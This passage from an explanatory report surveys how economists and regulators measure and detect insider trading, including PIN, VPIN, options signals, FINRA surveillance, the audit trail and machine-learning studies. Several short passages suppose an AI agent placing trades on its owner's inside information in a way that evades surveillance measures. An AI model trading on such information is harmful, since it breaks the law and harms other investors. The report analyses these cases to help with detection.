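Spreads are public, but a real spread also has to cover the market maker's costs and profit. Costs and information affect successive prices differently. If the spread only covers costs, the price bounces between bid and ask, so a rise is often followed by a fall. In the example, where the whole spread comes from information, the trade after a purchase at $10.10 is at $10.20 or $10.00 with nearly equal probability, so the price has no tendency to return. *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) turned the theory into a measure. It used New York Stock Exchange prices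 from 1981 to 1983 to split the spread into an information part and a part for everything else.

### PIN: the share of trades that are informed

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996), in *Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks*, proposed a way to estimate the share of trades that come from informed traders. They called it the probability of informed trading, or PIN:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + εb + εs)

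- α is the probability that private news about the company arrives on a given day.
- μ is the average number of orders that informed traders place on a day with news. They all buy if the news is good and all sell if it is bad.
- εb and εs are the average numbers of buy and sell orders that liquidity traders place each day, whether or not there is news.

If private news arrives on one day in five and brings 150 informed orders, and liquidity traders place 85 buy orders and 85 sell orders a day, then αμ is 0.2 × 150 = 30, and PIN is 30 / (30 + 85 + 85), or 15%. This is an average over very different days, since four days out of five have no informed orders, while on a day with good news about 150 of 320 orders are informed, or 47%.

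The analyst can't observe these quantities directly, only how many trades buyers and sellers initiated each day. In the example, most days would have roughly 85 of each, and a few would have about 235 on one side and 85 on the other. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of α, μ, εb and εs that make the actual counts most probable. In effect, it treats the usual level of trading as liquidity trading and any large one-sided surplus as informed trading.

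If good and bad news are equally likely and liquidity traders buy as often as they sell, the opening spread equals PIN multiplied by the difference between the stock's high and low values. For the stock worth $11 or $9, a PIN of 15% gives a spread of 30 cents. Kiefer and colleagues found that PIN was lower for heavily traded stocks in their sample of New York Stock Exchange companies, which helps to explain why less traded stocks have wider spreads.

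One-sided surpluses also have causes other than informed trading. An index fund may need to buy a stock that has just joined the index, or a broker may split one pension fund's purchase into 150 small orders. PIN would count all of these orders as informed. It would also miss an insider who places five orders, because the number of purchases by liquidity traders in the example typically varies by about nine from day to day.

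PIN also assumes that informed traders place orders at the same rate whatever happens to the price, whereas the insider in Kyle's model buys less as the price approaches the true value. According to Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, Kerry Back and colleagues (2016) combined PIN's assumptions about news with a strategic insider like Kyle's, and concluded that order flow alone is not enough to identify private information.

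### Order imbalance and Amihud's ratio

Absolute order imbalance is a simpler measure that captures much of what PIN does. It is the absolute difference between the numbers of buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades, divided by the total number of trades. In the PIN example, a day with good news has an imbalance of 150/320, or 47%. Averaged over many days, news days contribute a difference of 30 trades out of 200, or 15%, the same as PIN. Purchases and sales also differ by chance, by about ten trades on an ordinary day, which raises the figure to about 19%.

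An analyst can calculate order imbalance for a single day or hour without fitting a model. When Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, tested measures against illegal trades, order imbalance was one of the few that reliably indicated them, though only when the information would soon become public.

Market data often don't record who initiated a trade, so analysts have to infer it. The common tick rule counts a trade as a purchase if its price is higher than the previous trade's, and as a sale if it is lower. Even with perfect records of who initiated each trade, an insider's purchase can be counted as a sale. This happens when the insider posts an offer to buy and somebody accepts it, because the seller then initiated the trade.

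Yakov Amihud's illiquidity ratio, from 2002, avoids this problem by ignoring the direction of trades. It needs only daily prices and volumes:

illiquidity = average of (absolute daily return / daily dollar volume)

If a stock moves 2% on a day when $10 million of it changes hands, the ratio for that day is 0.2% per million dollars. A small company's stock that moves 3% on $500,000 of trading has a ratio of 6% per million. The ratio is a rough substitute for Kyle's lambda, and researchers can calculate it for markets and decades where no order data survive.

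The ratio of a stock's absolute daily return to its dollar volume can easily mislead as a sign of insider trading. Public news moves prices and so can raise the ratio even when nobody has inside information. Insider trading can also lower the ratio. Suppose a stock would have returned 2% on $10 million of volume, but an insider buys $2 million of it, raising the return to 2.1% and the volume to $12 million. The ratio falls from 0.2% to 0.175% per million dollars, so the stock looks more liquid on the day the insider traded.

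### VPIN and the dispute over it

PIN became difficult to estimate once computers were trading thousands of times a minute. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, proposed a faster version called VPIN, for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. An analyst calculates it in three steps:

1. Divide the stream of trades into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time. For futures on the S&P 500 index, buckets of 200,000 contracts would give about nine a day on average, and many more on busy days.
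2. Estimate how much of the volume was buying from how far the price moved over short stretches of trading. No movement counts as half buying and half selling. A rise of one standard deviation counts as about 84% buying and 16% selling.
3. Take the absolute difference between buying and selling in each bucket, average it over the most recent buckets, and divide by the bucket size. If every bucket had 84% buying and 16% selling, VPIN would be 68%.

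Easley and colleagues recommended VPIN as a warning that market makers were losing money to better-informed traders and might withdraw. Their main example was the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. They reported that VPIN had risen for hours and reached a record just before the crash, and suggested that regulators could use such readings to slow or halt trading. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it.

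Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko rejected nearly all of this. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, they found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they counted 49 earlier days, or 8.1% of their pre-crash sample, on which VPIN had exceeded its level at the start of the crash. The VIX, a widely published index of expected stock market volatility, gave a stronger signal earlier on the day of the crash when they compared it with its average over the previous month.

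Andersen and Bondarenko's more basic objection is to the second step. Inferring buying and selling from the size of price movements makes VPIN largely a measure of recent volatility. Volatile periods tend to continue, so almost anything that rises with volatility, including the spread and the number of trades, will also predict later volatility. Once they controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN had no predictive power. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (2013), they also recalculated VPIN from records of which side had initiated each trade, and found the opposite of the pattern that Easley and colleagues had described.

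In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) argued that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and that independent research supported their findings. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that those studies confirmed VPIN's correlation with later volatility but never compared it with simpler predictors.

The critics have the better case. The price-based method counts a period with no price change as evenly split between buying and selling, even if buyers initiated every trade. To show that VPIN measures informed trading, its supporters would need evidence that it predicts something volume and volatility don't.

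VPIN would have limited use against insider trading even if it worked as intended. Easley and colleagues define information broadly enough to include a sudden demand for hedging. They also tested VPIN on stock index and oil futures, and inside knowledge of a single takeover would hardly affect an index of 500 companies.

### Options

An insider who knows about a takeover can buy call options instead of the stock. A call gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a stock trades at $10 and a bid at $13 is coming. A call with a month left and a fixed price of $11 is out-of-the-money, meaning that its fixed price is above the stock's price. It might cost only 10 cents, because few people expect the stock to rise that far. With $10,000, an insider could buy 1,000 shares and make $3,000 from the bid. The same money would buy calls on 100,000 shares,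 which would be worth $2 each after the announcement, for a profit of $190,000. If no bid arrives in time, the calls expire worthless, but an insider has good reason to expect one.

Options suit people with valuable information and little money. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta collected 5,058 trades from SEC insider trading cases and found that 30% of them used options. On the days when these insiders traded, they accounted for more than 10% of the volume in the stock and more than 30% in the options, so their trades should be easier to see in the options market. However, the sample includes only insiders who were caught. Ahern suggests that sophisticated insiders avoid options, because the SEC has treated buying short-dated, out-of-the-money ones as strong evidence of insider trading.

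Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements*, looked for unusual option volume before 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012, much as an event study looks for unusual returns. Volume was abnormally high before about 25% of the takeovers, and the effect was larger in short-dated, out-of-the-money calls, as one would expect if the buyers knew that a bid was close. Chance must account for some of these cases, but even a test with a 10% false-alert rate would flag only 10% of takeovers if there were no unusual trading.

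Augustin and colleagues then considered innocent explanations for the abnormal activity, such as press rumors, speculation on likely targets, and public filings by activist investors. They concluded that these were unlikely to account for more than half of it. This approach comes closer to measuring insider trading than PIN or λ can, but it works by elimination, so the remainder would include any trading with an innocent explanation they overlooked.

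Some of the trading before a bid may be a response to press rumors, since many UK bids leak to newspapers. However, *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Rumors* (2020) examined 1,638 US companies and found that option volume was already abnormally high in the five days before the rumor, again mainly in out-of-the-money calls. People who read the rumor in the press can't have caused that increase. The buyers may have heard the rumor privately, or some of them may have started it.

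### Insiders and skilled analysts

All of these measures rest on the assumption that informed trading leaves a trace in volumes, prices or spreads. The mathematics is the same however the traders got their information. Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders insiders, but add that they "may merely be individuals who are particularly skillful in processing public information".

In the Kyle example, a lawyer who has read the merger agreement would buy 200,000 shares, move the price by $2 and expect to make $400,000. An analyst who had worked out from public accounts that the company was worth $4 more would do the same. A PIN of 15% could come entirely from trades by such analysts. Abnormal option volume before a takeover is more suspicious, because public accounts rarely reveal when a bid will come, but it doesn't show how any particular buyer knew about the bid.

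AI agents could make these measures harder to interpret. An agent that reads a court ruling and trades within seconds of its publication is informed as these models define it, but its trading is lawful. If many such agents entered the market, spreads and estimates of λ and PIN could rise without any increase in insider trading.

A sudden change in enforcement can help separate the two groups, at least for the market as a whole, because only people who trade illegally have a reason to stop. In a study quoted in Quantpedia's *How Common is Insider Trading?*, Oleg Bondarenko and Dmitriy Muravyev applied this idea to the put-call ratio, which divides purchases of new put options (which gain value when a stock falls) by purchases of new calls. From May 2005 to October 2009, the tenth of S&P 500 stocks with the highest ratios underperformed the tenth with the lowest by 0.24% over the following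 week, or about 12% a year.

On October 16, 2009, the FBI arrested the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam for insider trading. Soon afterwards, the ratio stopped predicting returns, and purchases of new options began to decline. Bondarenko and Muravyev concluded that the informed trading in these options had been based on inside information, and that insider trading had been far more common than the number of prosecutions implied.

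A single date is weak evidence for that conclusion. Other researchers had published the put-call signal in 2006, so investors may have traded on it until it stopped working, although that would probably have weakened it gradually. The UK's market cleanliness statistic also began to fall in the last quarter of 2009. Prosecutors may have frightened insiders in both countries, or the end of the financial crisis may have changed both markets.

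## From market totals to single accounts: surveillance since the 2000s

Measures such as PIN and Kyle's lambda describe all the trading in a stock, but a regulator can only bring a case against a particular person or firm. It has to find the accounts that bought before the news and work out which owners could have known about it. In the 1980s, American exchanges used computers to flag a stock when its price or volume moved beyond a set limit, and staff then asked brokers which customers had traded it. Brokers answered on paper forms called blue sheets, after their color. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, and regulators still use it.

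### SONAR and the search backwards from news

In December 2001, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which supervised American brokers, began using a system called SONAR (Securities Observation, News Analysis and Regulation). The association became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007. FINRA now watches for insider trading on behalf of all US stock and options exchanges.

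An unusual price movement is more suspicious if important news follows it, so SONAR looked for the two together. Text-mining software searched news stories and company filings for events that could move a share price. Statistical models looked for unusual prices and trading volumes, and a set of rules combined the evidence to decide when to issue an alert. According to a description published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, SONAR processed 8,500 to 18,000 news stories, about 1,000 company filings and 25,000 securities each day. It produced 50 to 60 alerts a day, or about one for every 450 securities. Human analysts reviewed every alert and referred some for further action.

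FINRA still works backwards from news. In FINRA's podcast interview *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), Karen Braine, who runs the detection program, said her staff narrow the millions of trades around an announcement down to the most suspicious accounts. They then look for links between the owners of those accounts and the people who knew about the deal, using evidence such as social media and how close together they live. An investigation takes about six to eight months and ends in a referral of 10 to 30 pages.

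Market data may supply only a small part of the proof of insider trading. Tyler Loudon's wife worked on acquisitions at the oil company BP. He learned from her, partly by overhearing her calls at home, that BP was buying TravelCenters, and he made $1.76 million by buying 46,000 TravelCenters shares. According to Braine's *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading*, the stock rose by more than 70% on the announcement, which prompted FINRA to investigate and send questions to both companies. Loudon's wife mentioned the questions to him, he confessed to her a week later, and she told her supervisor. The evidence that he had used inside information came from his confession.

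A search that begins with one company's news can also miss trades in another company. Matthew Panuwat knew that his employer was about to be bought. He bought options in a similar company, whose price rose after the deal became public, and made over $100,000. A US court accepted the SEC's argument that this could count as insider trading. An analyst looking for such trades would also have to check competitors, suppliers and customers, which adds a lot of innocent trading to the search.

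### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Asking brokers for records is slow, and each request covers a limited period. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. They told the SEC in July 2024 that it was complete.

Brokers and exchanges report to an audit trail whenever an order for stocks or listed options is received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed. Identifiers link these reports, so software can join them into one history of the order. A separate customer identifier connects orders that the same person places through different brokers. If an insider buys 700 shares through each of three brokers, each broker sees a small purchase, but an analyst with access to the audit trail can see one customer buying 2,100 shares. If an AI agent trades in its owner's account, its orders would presumably appear under the owner's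 identifier.

Sam Draddy, who heads FINRA's market abuse unit, said in the podcast that the audit trail arrives in nearly real time and removes the limits on how far back a review can go. By the SEC's count, it recorded 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024.

The audit trail no longer contains customers' names. The SEC let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting social security numbers in 2020, and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete the personal details already in the database. An analyst can still follow one customer across brokers by a code, but has to ask a broker who the customer is. The electronic blue sheets give the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, but they cover only completed trades, while the audit trail holds the full order history.

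More data hasn't brought more referrals. According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA processed an average of 315 billion market events a day in 2020 and 716 billion in 2024, while its yearly referrals for market abuse of all kinds fell from 1,781 to 1,369. Much of the additional data is probably price quotes, which reveal little about insiders, and there may have been less abuse to find. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that recording more of the market is enough to catch more people.

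### Starting from the trader

Investigators can also start with the accounts and look for owners whose trades are improbably successful across different stocks. The SEC set up a Market Abuse Unit in 2010, and the unit's Analysis and Detection Center searches trading records for such people. By 2015, the SEC was crediting the center's staff in its announcements of new cases.

An account can look suspicious through luck alone. Suppose an account buys shares in ten companies, each time shortly before news, and the price rises every time. If each rise had an even chance, one account in 1,024 would manage this by luck. If a million innocent accounts each made ten such purchases, about 977 would have perfect records. After 20 purchases each, only about one would.

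Repeated trading therefore reveals an insider even when each purchase is too small to move the price. This approach is much better than an event study at detecting an AI agent that keeps making small trades on its owner's inside information. It can't identify someone who trades on inside information only once.

Surveillance also depends on knowing who is behind an account. FINRA describes an investment banker who tipped off his father about a deal. After FINRA asked about the father's trading, the son passed on tips about three more deals, and a friend of the father placed those trades. They made about $1 million. The friend's account had no obvious connection to the bank, and the decisive evidence came from the friend himself, who began cooperating with the government and secretly recorded the father.

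### Reports from brokers, and tips

In the EU, brokers have a legal duty to do much of this searching. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges, and anyone who arranges or executes trades professionally, to have systems for detecting suspicious trading. They must notify the regulator without delay if they reasonably suspect insider trading or market manipulation, and they must not tell the customer. An older EU law covered only completed transactions. Since July 2016, the duty has also covered orders, even cancelled ones, and the notices have been called suspicious transaction and order reports. The UK has kept this duty. American brokers must similarly report suspicious activity to the Treasury under money-laundering law.

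A broker can't see what its customers do elsewhere, but it may know things that aren't in a regulator's database, such as what a customer's job is or whether an account belongs to an AI agent.

Regulators also receive tips from the public and referrals from exchanges. Markets Media mentions two SEC cases that began when Nasdaq alerted FINRA. In one, the SEC charged an investment banker with giving his plumber inside information in exchange for a new bathroom.

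There seems to be no published figure for the share of insider trading cases that begin with a tip. Braine writes only that "many" of the SEC's cases start with FINRA's investigators or stem from their work. FINRA made more than 450 insider trading referrals in 2023. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025), in *Needles in a haystack*, put the SEC's insider trading prosecutions in 2024 at 34. That is about one for every 13 of FINRA's 2023 referrals, but the comparison is rough because cases can take years, several referrals may concern the same scheme, and some referrals go to other agencies.

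Without the missing figure, we can't judge how well surveillance works from the number of prosecutions. If a colleague reported the insider, the case is no evidence that an analyst would have found the trades.

### The FCA's Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio

The FCA's measure based on individual traders, the Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio, covers trading shortly before price-sensitive announcements that moved the price significantly. It counts trading as potentially anomalous when:

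1. the participant does not typically trade in that instrument;
2. the participant traded significantly more in the direction of the news, for example by buying before a takeover bid; and
3. the participant made a significant profit from positions opened just before the announcement.

The latest value is 5.5% for 2025, up from 4.1% in 2024. The FCA's annual page mistakenly dates both values 2024, but the table in its *OE-M08* has the correct years and also gives rounded values of 5% for 2022 and 3% for 2023. The 2025 value is the highest of the four, but it is so close to the 2022 value that the increase may not mean much.

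The 5.5% ratio applies only to trading during these sensitive periods, and the FCA says such trading was 0.5% of the total. The potentially anomalous part is therefore about 0.03% of all trading.

This measure is much closer than the market cleanliness statistic to how an investigator would think about a case. An investigator would want an explanation from someone who suddenly buys an unfamiliar stock just before good news and makes a lot of money from it. The explanation may be innocent. A person who reads about a possible bid in the newspaper and buys the target's shares for the first time could easily meet all three criteria. The FCA doesn't report how many potentially anomalous trades turn out to be illegal, or how high the ratio would be in a market without insiders.

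The criteria also exclude some obvious insiders. A director who sells long-held shares before a profit warning is trading a familiar stock, and avoids a loss rather than making a profit on a new position. A fund manager who regularly trades a stock would fail the first test even with inside information about it. A newly opened account, such as one for an AI agent, has little or no history to compare its trades with.

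### Machine learning on account records and insiders' filings

The FCA chose its three criteria in advance, but machine learning can find patterns in the data instead. The two main approaches are supervised methods, which learn from examples labeled as lawful or unlawful, and unsupervised methods, which look for unusual behavior without using labels. Labels for insider trading are scarce and cover only people who were caught.

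In *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection*, Mazzarisi and Ravagnani (2024) and colleagues at universities and at Consob, the Italian market regulator, applied unsupervised methods to records of individual investors' trades in Italian stocks around takeover bids. The first method groups investors by how they trade, then looks for those whose trading just before a bid differs from both their own past trading and what similar investors are doing. For example, someone who normally makes small trades in both directions might suddenly buy heavily while others in the same group carry on as usual. The second method looks for small groups of investors who all trade the same way, profitably and at the same time, which may mean they are sharing information.

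Comparing investors with their peers helps to rule out innocent causes. If a newspaper story leads thousands of small investors to buy, one more buyer won't stand out. The data came from real trading around real bids, but none of the investors was labelled as a proven offender, so the study can't measure recall or the false-alert rate. The method produces a list of investors for Consob's staff to look into. Researchers outside a regulator rarely get records like these, although some prediction markets publish every trade by wallet.

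Jaeger and colleagues used public data instead. US law requires directors, top executives and major shareholders to report trades in their company's shares on Form 4 within two business days. Most of these trades are legal. The researchers searched about 2.9 million of them, from 2014 to 2024, for pairs of insiders at the same company who repeatedly traded at the same time.

The method matches each trade by one insider with the other's nearest trade in the same direction. A trade on the same day scores 1, and the score falls by a seventh for each day between the two trades, reaching zero after a week. The pair's similarity is the average score over all trades. Two insiders whose trades were always one day apart would score 6/7, or about 0.86. The method links a pair only if both have at least eight trades, they overlap in at least four weeks, and their similarity is above 0.8.

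Insiders at the same company often trade together for ordinary reasons. Many companies let them trade only for a few weeks each quarter, and they all see the same public news. The researchers therefore compared the real network with two artificial ones:

- In the first, each insider makes as many trades as in reality, but on random days within the periods when trading would normally be allowed. This shows how much overlap comes from the trading windows alone.
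- In the second, the dates of all trades stay the same, but the researchers shuffle the insiders' names within each company and quarter. This shows how much comes from everyone reacting to the same events.

The real network contained coordination that neither comparison explained, including two clusters of family members who consistently traded together. This doesn't prove an offense, since relatives may share a financial adviser or sell on the same schedule for tax reasons. Again, there are no labels and no measure of accuracy. The eight-trade requirement also excludes many insiders, because the average insider in the data traded on only six or seven days in the decade.

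The accuracy figures reported by supervised studies can look very impressive. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, also used Form 4 filings. They combined 1,992 trades labeled unlawful with 1,992 randomly chosen lawful ones, and described each trade by up to 110 features of the trade, the insider and the company's finances. Their model used gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They trained the model on 80% of the trades, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 100 times with different lawful trades.

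With all 110 features, the model classified 99% of the trades correctly. In a smaller experiment with 320 trades, it classified 89% correctly. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues had reached 85% with the same technique.

These figures come from a dataset in which half of the trades are unlawful, but in real markets the share is tiny. Neupane and Griva drew their lawful trades from a pool of 9.6 million. If the 1,992 unlawful trades were the only ones, a model that misclassified 1% of each kind would correctly flag about 1,970 of them, along with 96,000 lawful trades. Only about one alert in 50 would be right, compared with 99 in 100 in the balanced test. Such alerts might still be useful for deciding where to look first, but they would be far from sufficient to identify offenders.

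Neupane and Griva also don't explain who classified the 1,992 trades as unlawful, so it isn't clear whether the trades are proven offenses, accusations or something else. Several of them probably involve the same company, whose debt and profitability would be similar in each. If some of those trades were in the training set and others in the test set, the model could score well by recognizing the company rather than unlawful trading. Neupane and Griva don't describe any step to prevent this. It would be much better to train the model on older cases and test whether it finds later ones at different companies, among a realistic number of lawful trades.

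In *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which features matter and why. They split each of the model's predictions into the contributions of individual features, then used a causal forest, which estimates how the outcome would change if one feature changed and the others did not. Four features had statistically significant effects: whether the insider was a director, the company's price relative to its book value, the stock's return, and how strongly the stock moved with the market.

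The word "causal" is too strong here. If regulators examine directors more closely than other insiders, directors are more likely to be caught, and the model can't separate this from being more likely to offend. The abstract claims high accuracy but gives no number. It also doesn't state whether the unlawful trades were proven offenses or what share of the data they made up, and readers need both to judge the claim.

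Both supervised studies and Jaeger and colleagues' network are about company insiders who report their own trades. They can't cover a takeover lawyer, a director's brother-in-law or an AI agent in a customer's brokerage account, because none of these files a Form 4. The Italian approach is easier to apply to agents because it needs only a record of what each account bought and sold.

### What regulators were building in late 2026

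Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on December 4 that agencies were already using AI to monitor communication and exposures (how much firms could lose on their positions). Those tasks are different from picking out an insider's trades. FINRA has also continued to upgrade its systems. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $27.7 million of spending in 2025 on tools for examinations, investigations and other regulatory work, with some projects continuing into 2026 and beyond.

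The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, is developing such tools. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told members of Congress that the agency was investing in AI and in surveillance systems to detect suspicious trading, according to the futures industry association FIA. The agency had 543 full-time staff, down from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, which gives it a strong motive to automate. FedScoop reports that the CFTC's 2027 budget proposal includes an extra $11 million for its data division. In October, Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* still described the work as under way.

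PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported in July that the UK's FCA was among the regulators building their own AI agents, partly because they struggle to hire enough people. Using agents to help FCA staff review cases and notice gaps in intelligence was still only an idea in October. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested it in a draft speech cited in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Human specialists would keep the difficult decisions. ESMA is at a similar stage. Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that ESMA's executive director, Natasha Cazenave, set out her ambitions for AI and the obstacles to them at a conference in Paris.

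The largest planned change in the US concerns who runs the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is still about $156 million after cuts. In August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told the system's operators that he had asked staff to draft a rule under which exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or its appointee (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The existing infrastructure would stay in use. The SEC would still have to adopt the rule, and Atkins doesn't expect the transition to finish before late 2027.

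## Tests against known illegal trades, 2015 to 2022

Economists used spreads, price impact and order imbalances as signs of informed trading for decades before they had much chance to check them. They needed a large set of trades by people who certainly knew something the market didn't. They found three such sets: legal purchases by activist investors, trades described in insider trading cases, and trades on stolen press releases.

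### Activist investors

Activist investors, who buy shares in a company to influence its management, must report to the SEC when they own more than 5% of an American company's shares. They file a form called Schedule 13D, which lists all their trades in the previous 60 days. The deadline is now five business days, but it was ten days until 2024. The share price usually rises around the filing because other investors expect the activist to make the company more valuable. Before the filing, the activist's plan is valuable information that other investors don't have.

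Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, found that prices rose on the days when activists bought, but standard measures of informed trading fell. An earlier version covering 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010 (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) reported that price impact was almost 30% below its average on those days, and Amihud's illiquidity ratio more than 45% below. Kyle's lambda and PIN also indicated less informed trading. The average activist spent $25.6 million in the 60 days before filing and, near the end of that period, accounted for 10–15% of the trading in the stock.

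Fos offers two explanations. The first is that activists time their trades. In Kyle's model, lambda halves on a day when liquidity traders trade twice as much. An activist who waits for such days moves the price less, and an analyst who compares days will find that informed trading coincides with a low lambda. The second is that activists often post offers to buy and wait for someone to accept. They earn the spread instead of paying it, and standard methods count the trade as a sale.

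Amihud's ratio falls partly because the activist's own purchases add to the volume in its denominator. That can't explain the fall in the other measures.

Activists are unusual in that they largely decide when their information becomes public. A lawyer who knows about a takeover doesn't choose the announcement date and may have only days to trade. Researchers used court records to test whether the measures work better on people with so little control over timing.

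### Stock and option trades from SEC cases

The SEC's complaints against insider traders usually describe what the traders knew, when they traded and how much. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta collected 453 cases from 2001 to 2015, involving 615 companies. In the 2017 draft of their study, which a journal published in 2019, they compared each measure on the day of an insider's trade with its level in the same stock 21 to 35 trading days earlier. They also subtracted the average for companies of similar size in the same industry to exclude industry-wide changes.

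The insiders had valuable information. When the news was good, the share price rose by more than 40% on average between the day of the trade and the morning after the announcement. The median trade came seven days before the news. Yet of nine measures based on stock data, only the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices changed as theory predicts. The bid-ask spread, order imbalance and Amihud's ratio all fell, as Amihud's ratio had for the activists.

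Option data, mainly volume, gave better results. Option volume and implied volatility (the size of future price moves that option prices imply) both rose on days when insiders traded. The most dependable sign was the ratio of option volume to stock volume. It rose before both takeovers and earnings announcements, whereas the stock measures showed nothing unusual before earnings announcements. The insiders' own orders made up a large part of the option volume, but the ratio still rose when Kacperczyk and Pagnotta excluded them, perhaps because other traders noticed the buying and joined in.

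The measures were weaker for skilled traders. About half of the insiders worked in finance or held senior executive jobs, and neither stock nor option volume was unusually high on the days they traded. Abnormal volume appeared only on days when the other insiders traded.

An insider who avoids options may still affect the options market. Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev (2015), in *Informed Trading and Option Prices*, found that activists traded only stocks in more than 97% of cases. On the days the activists bought, the usual measures of informed trading fell in the stock market but rose in the options market.

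### Ahern's test of urgency

In a 2018 working paper, Ahern tested whether insiders escape the measures by choosing when to trade. An insider who hears about a takeover six weeks ahead can wait for a busy day to buy, while one who hears about bad results three days ahead has to act quickly. If insiders do escape this way, the measures should work much better on the second insider.

The data covered 410 events at 312 companies, from cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013. Each event was one piece of news; 52% were takeovers and 28% were earnings announcements. The court documents usually gave the dates of the first leak and the trades. The leak came an average of 22.9 days before the announcement, with an average of four days in the more urgent half of the events and 43 days in the other half.

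Ahern defined urgency as one divided by the number of days between the leak and the announcement. A leak four days ahead has an urgency of 0.25, and one 40 days ahead has an urgency of 0.025. For each measure, Ahern then estimated a regression of this form:

chance of insider trading on a given day = β × measure + φ × (measure × urgency) + controls

If φ is positive, a high reading is a stronger sign of insider trading when the insider has less time. The controls removed fixed differences between events, such as one company's spread always being wider than another's, and the usual pattern in the run-up to an announcement. They also accounted for the stock's return and volume that day. A looser version of the test defined urgency by the number of days left until the announcement, regardless of when the leak happened.

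The sample had about 48,000 daily observations, from 120 days before each announcement to two days before, and insiders traded on 4.6% of those days. When Ahern ignored urgency, none of the measures was reliably higher on days with insider trading. Over the 40 days before good news, volume rose and share prices rose by about 8%, but spreads, lambda and order imbalance stayed flat or fell slightly.

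The relationship between spreads and insider trading depended on urgency. In the looser test, a spread one standard deviation wider made insider trading 0.6 percentage points less likely when there was no urgency, but 0.6 points more likely when urgency was one standard deviation higher. This 1.2-point difference is about a quarter of the 4.6% average. In the stricter test, the difference was about half as large but still statistically significant.

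Ahern then checked whether the measures were related to insider trading itself or only to getting caught. The SEC's press releases name the agencies that helped with a case. If FINRA helped, unusual market data probably played a larger part in starting the investigation. Spreads and price impact were related to FINRA's involvement, and lambda was no longer significant in cases without FINRA. Ahern inferred that FINRA's software monitors spreads but not patterns in the orders. FINRA doesn't publish its algorithm, so nobody outside can confirm this.

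Two measures passed all the checks in the 2018 version:

- Absolute order imbalance was higher when insiders traded under time pressure.
- The autocorrelation of order flow, which is the tendency of one buy order to follow another, was lower.

The list is different in Ahern's 2020 article. Order imbalance is still on it, but the second measure is now the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the bid and ask at that moment. If the bid is $9.98, the ask is $10.02 and someone pays $10.02, the effective spread is four cents. The effective spread was one of the measures tied to FINRA's involvement in 2018. The article's abstract doesn't explain the change, but it suggests that the results depend on modeling choices. Ahern had already found this for Kyle's lambda, where only two of eight ways to calculate it still worked in the stricter test of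 urgency.

In both versions, no measure works for long-lived information. This is a serious limitation because takeovers, which tend to have the largest price jumps, were more common in the half of the events with longer-lived information.

Even order imbalance is a weak sign of insider trading. In the looser test, its effect was 0.7 percentage points among stocks in which prosecutors already knew an insider had been active. Insider trading is much rarer in a typical stock on a typical day, so nearly all large imbalances there will have other causes.

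Ahern also compared insiders by occupation. When they had time, fund managers, analysts and corporate managers traded more on days when lambda was low, while junior employees and small business owners traded regardless of lambda. An AI agent could behave like the first group without trying to hide anything, because software built to buy cheaply will trade more when the market is liquid. An owner with a tip about next month's takeover could have such an agent place the orders.

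### Traders with a few hours to act

From 2010 to 2015, hackers broke into Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire, three companies that distribute press releases. They obtained earnings announcements hours before publication, traded on some and sold others. The traders made more than $100 million, often through ordinary personal brokerage accounts.

*Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) treats the break-ins as a natural experiment. A company typically uses only one newswire, and the hackers had access to each at different times. For example, they could read Marketwired's releases continuously from 2010 to 2013, but Business Wire's for only half of 2015. The paper therefore compares announcements the hackers could read with those they couldn't. It counts every exposed announcement, whether or not prosecutors had identified a trade. This dilutes the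 effect, because the hackers surely ignored many of the announcements, but it avoids relying on the trades that investigators happened to find.
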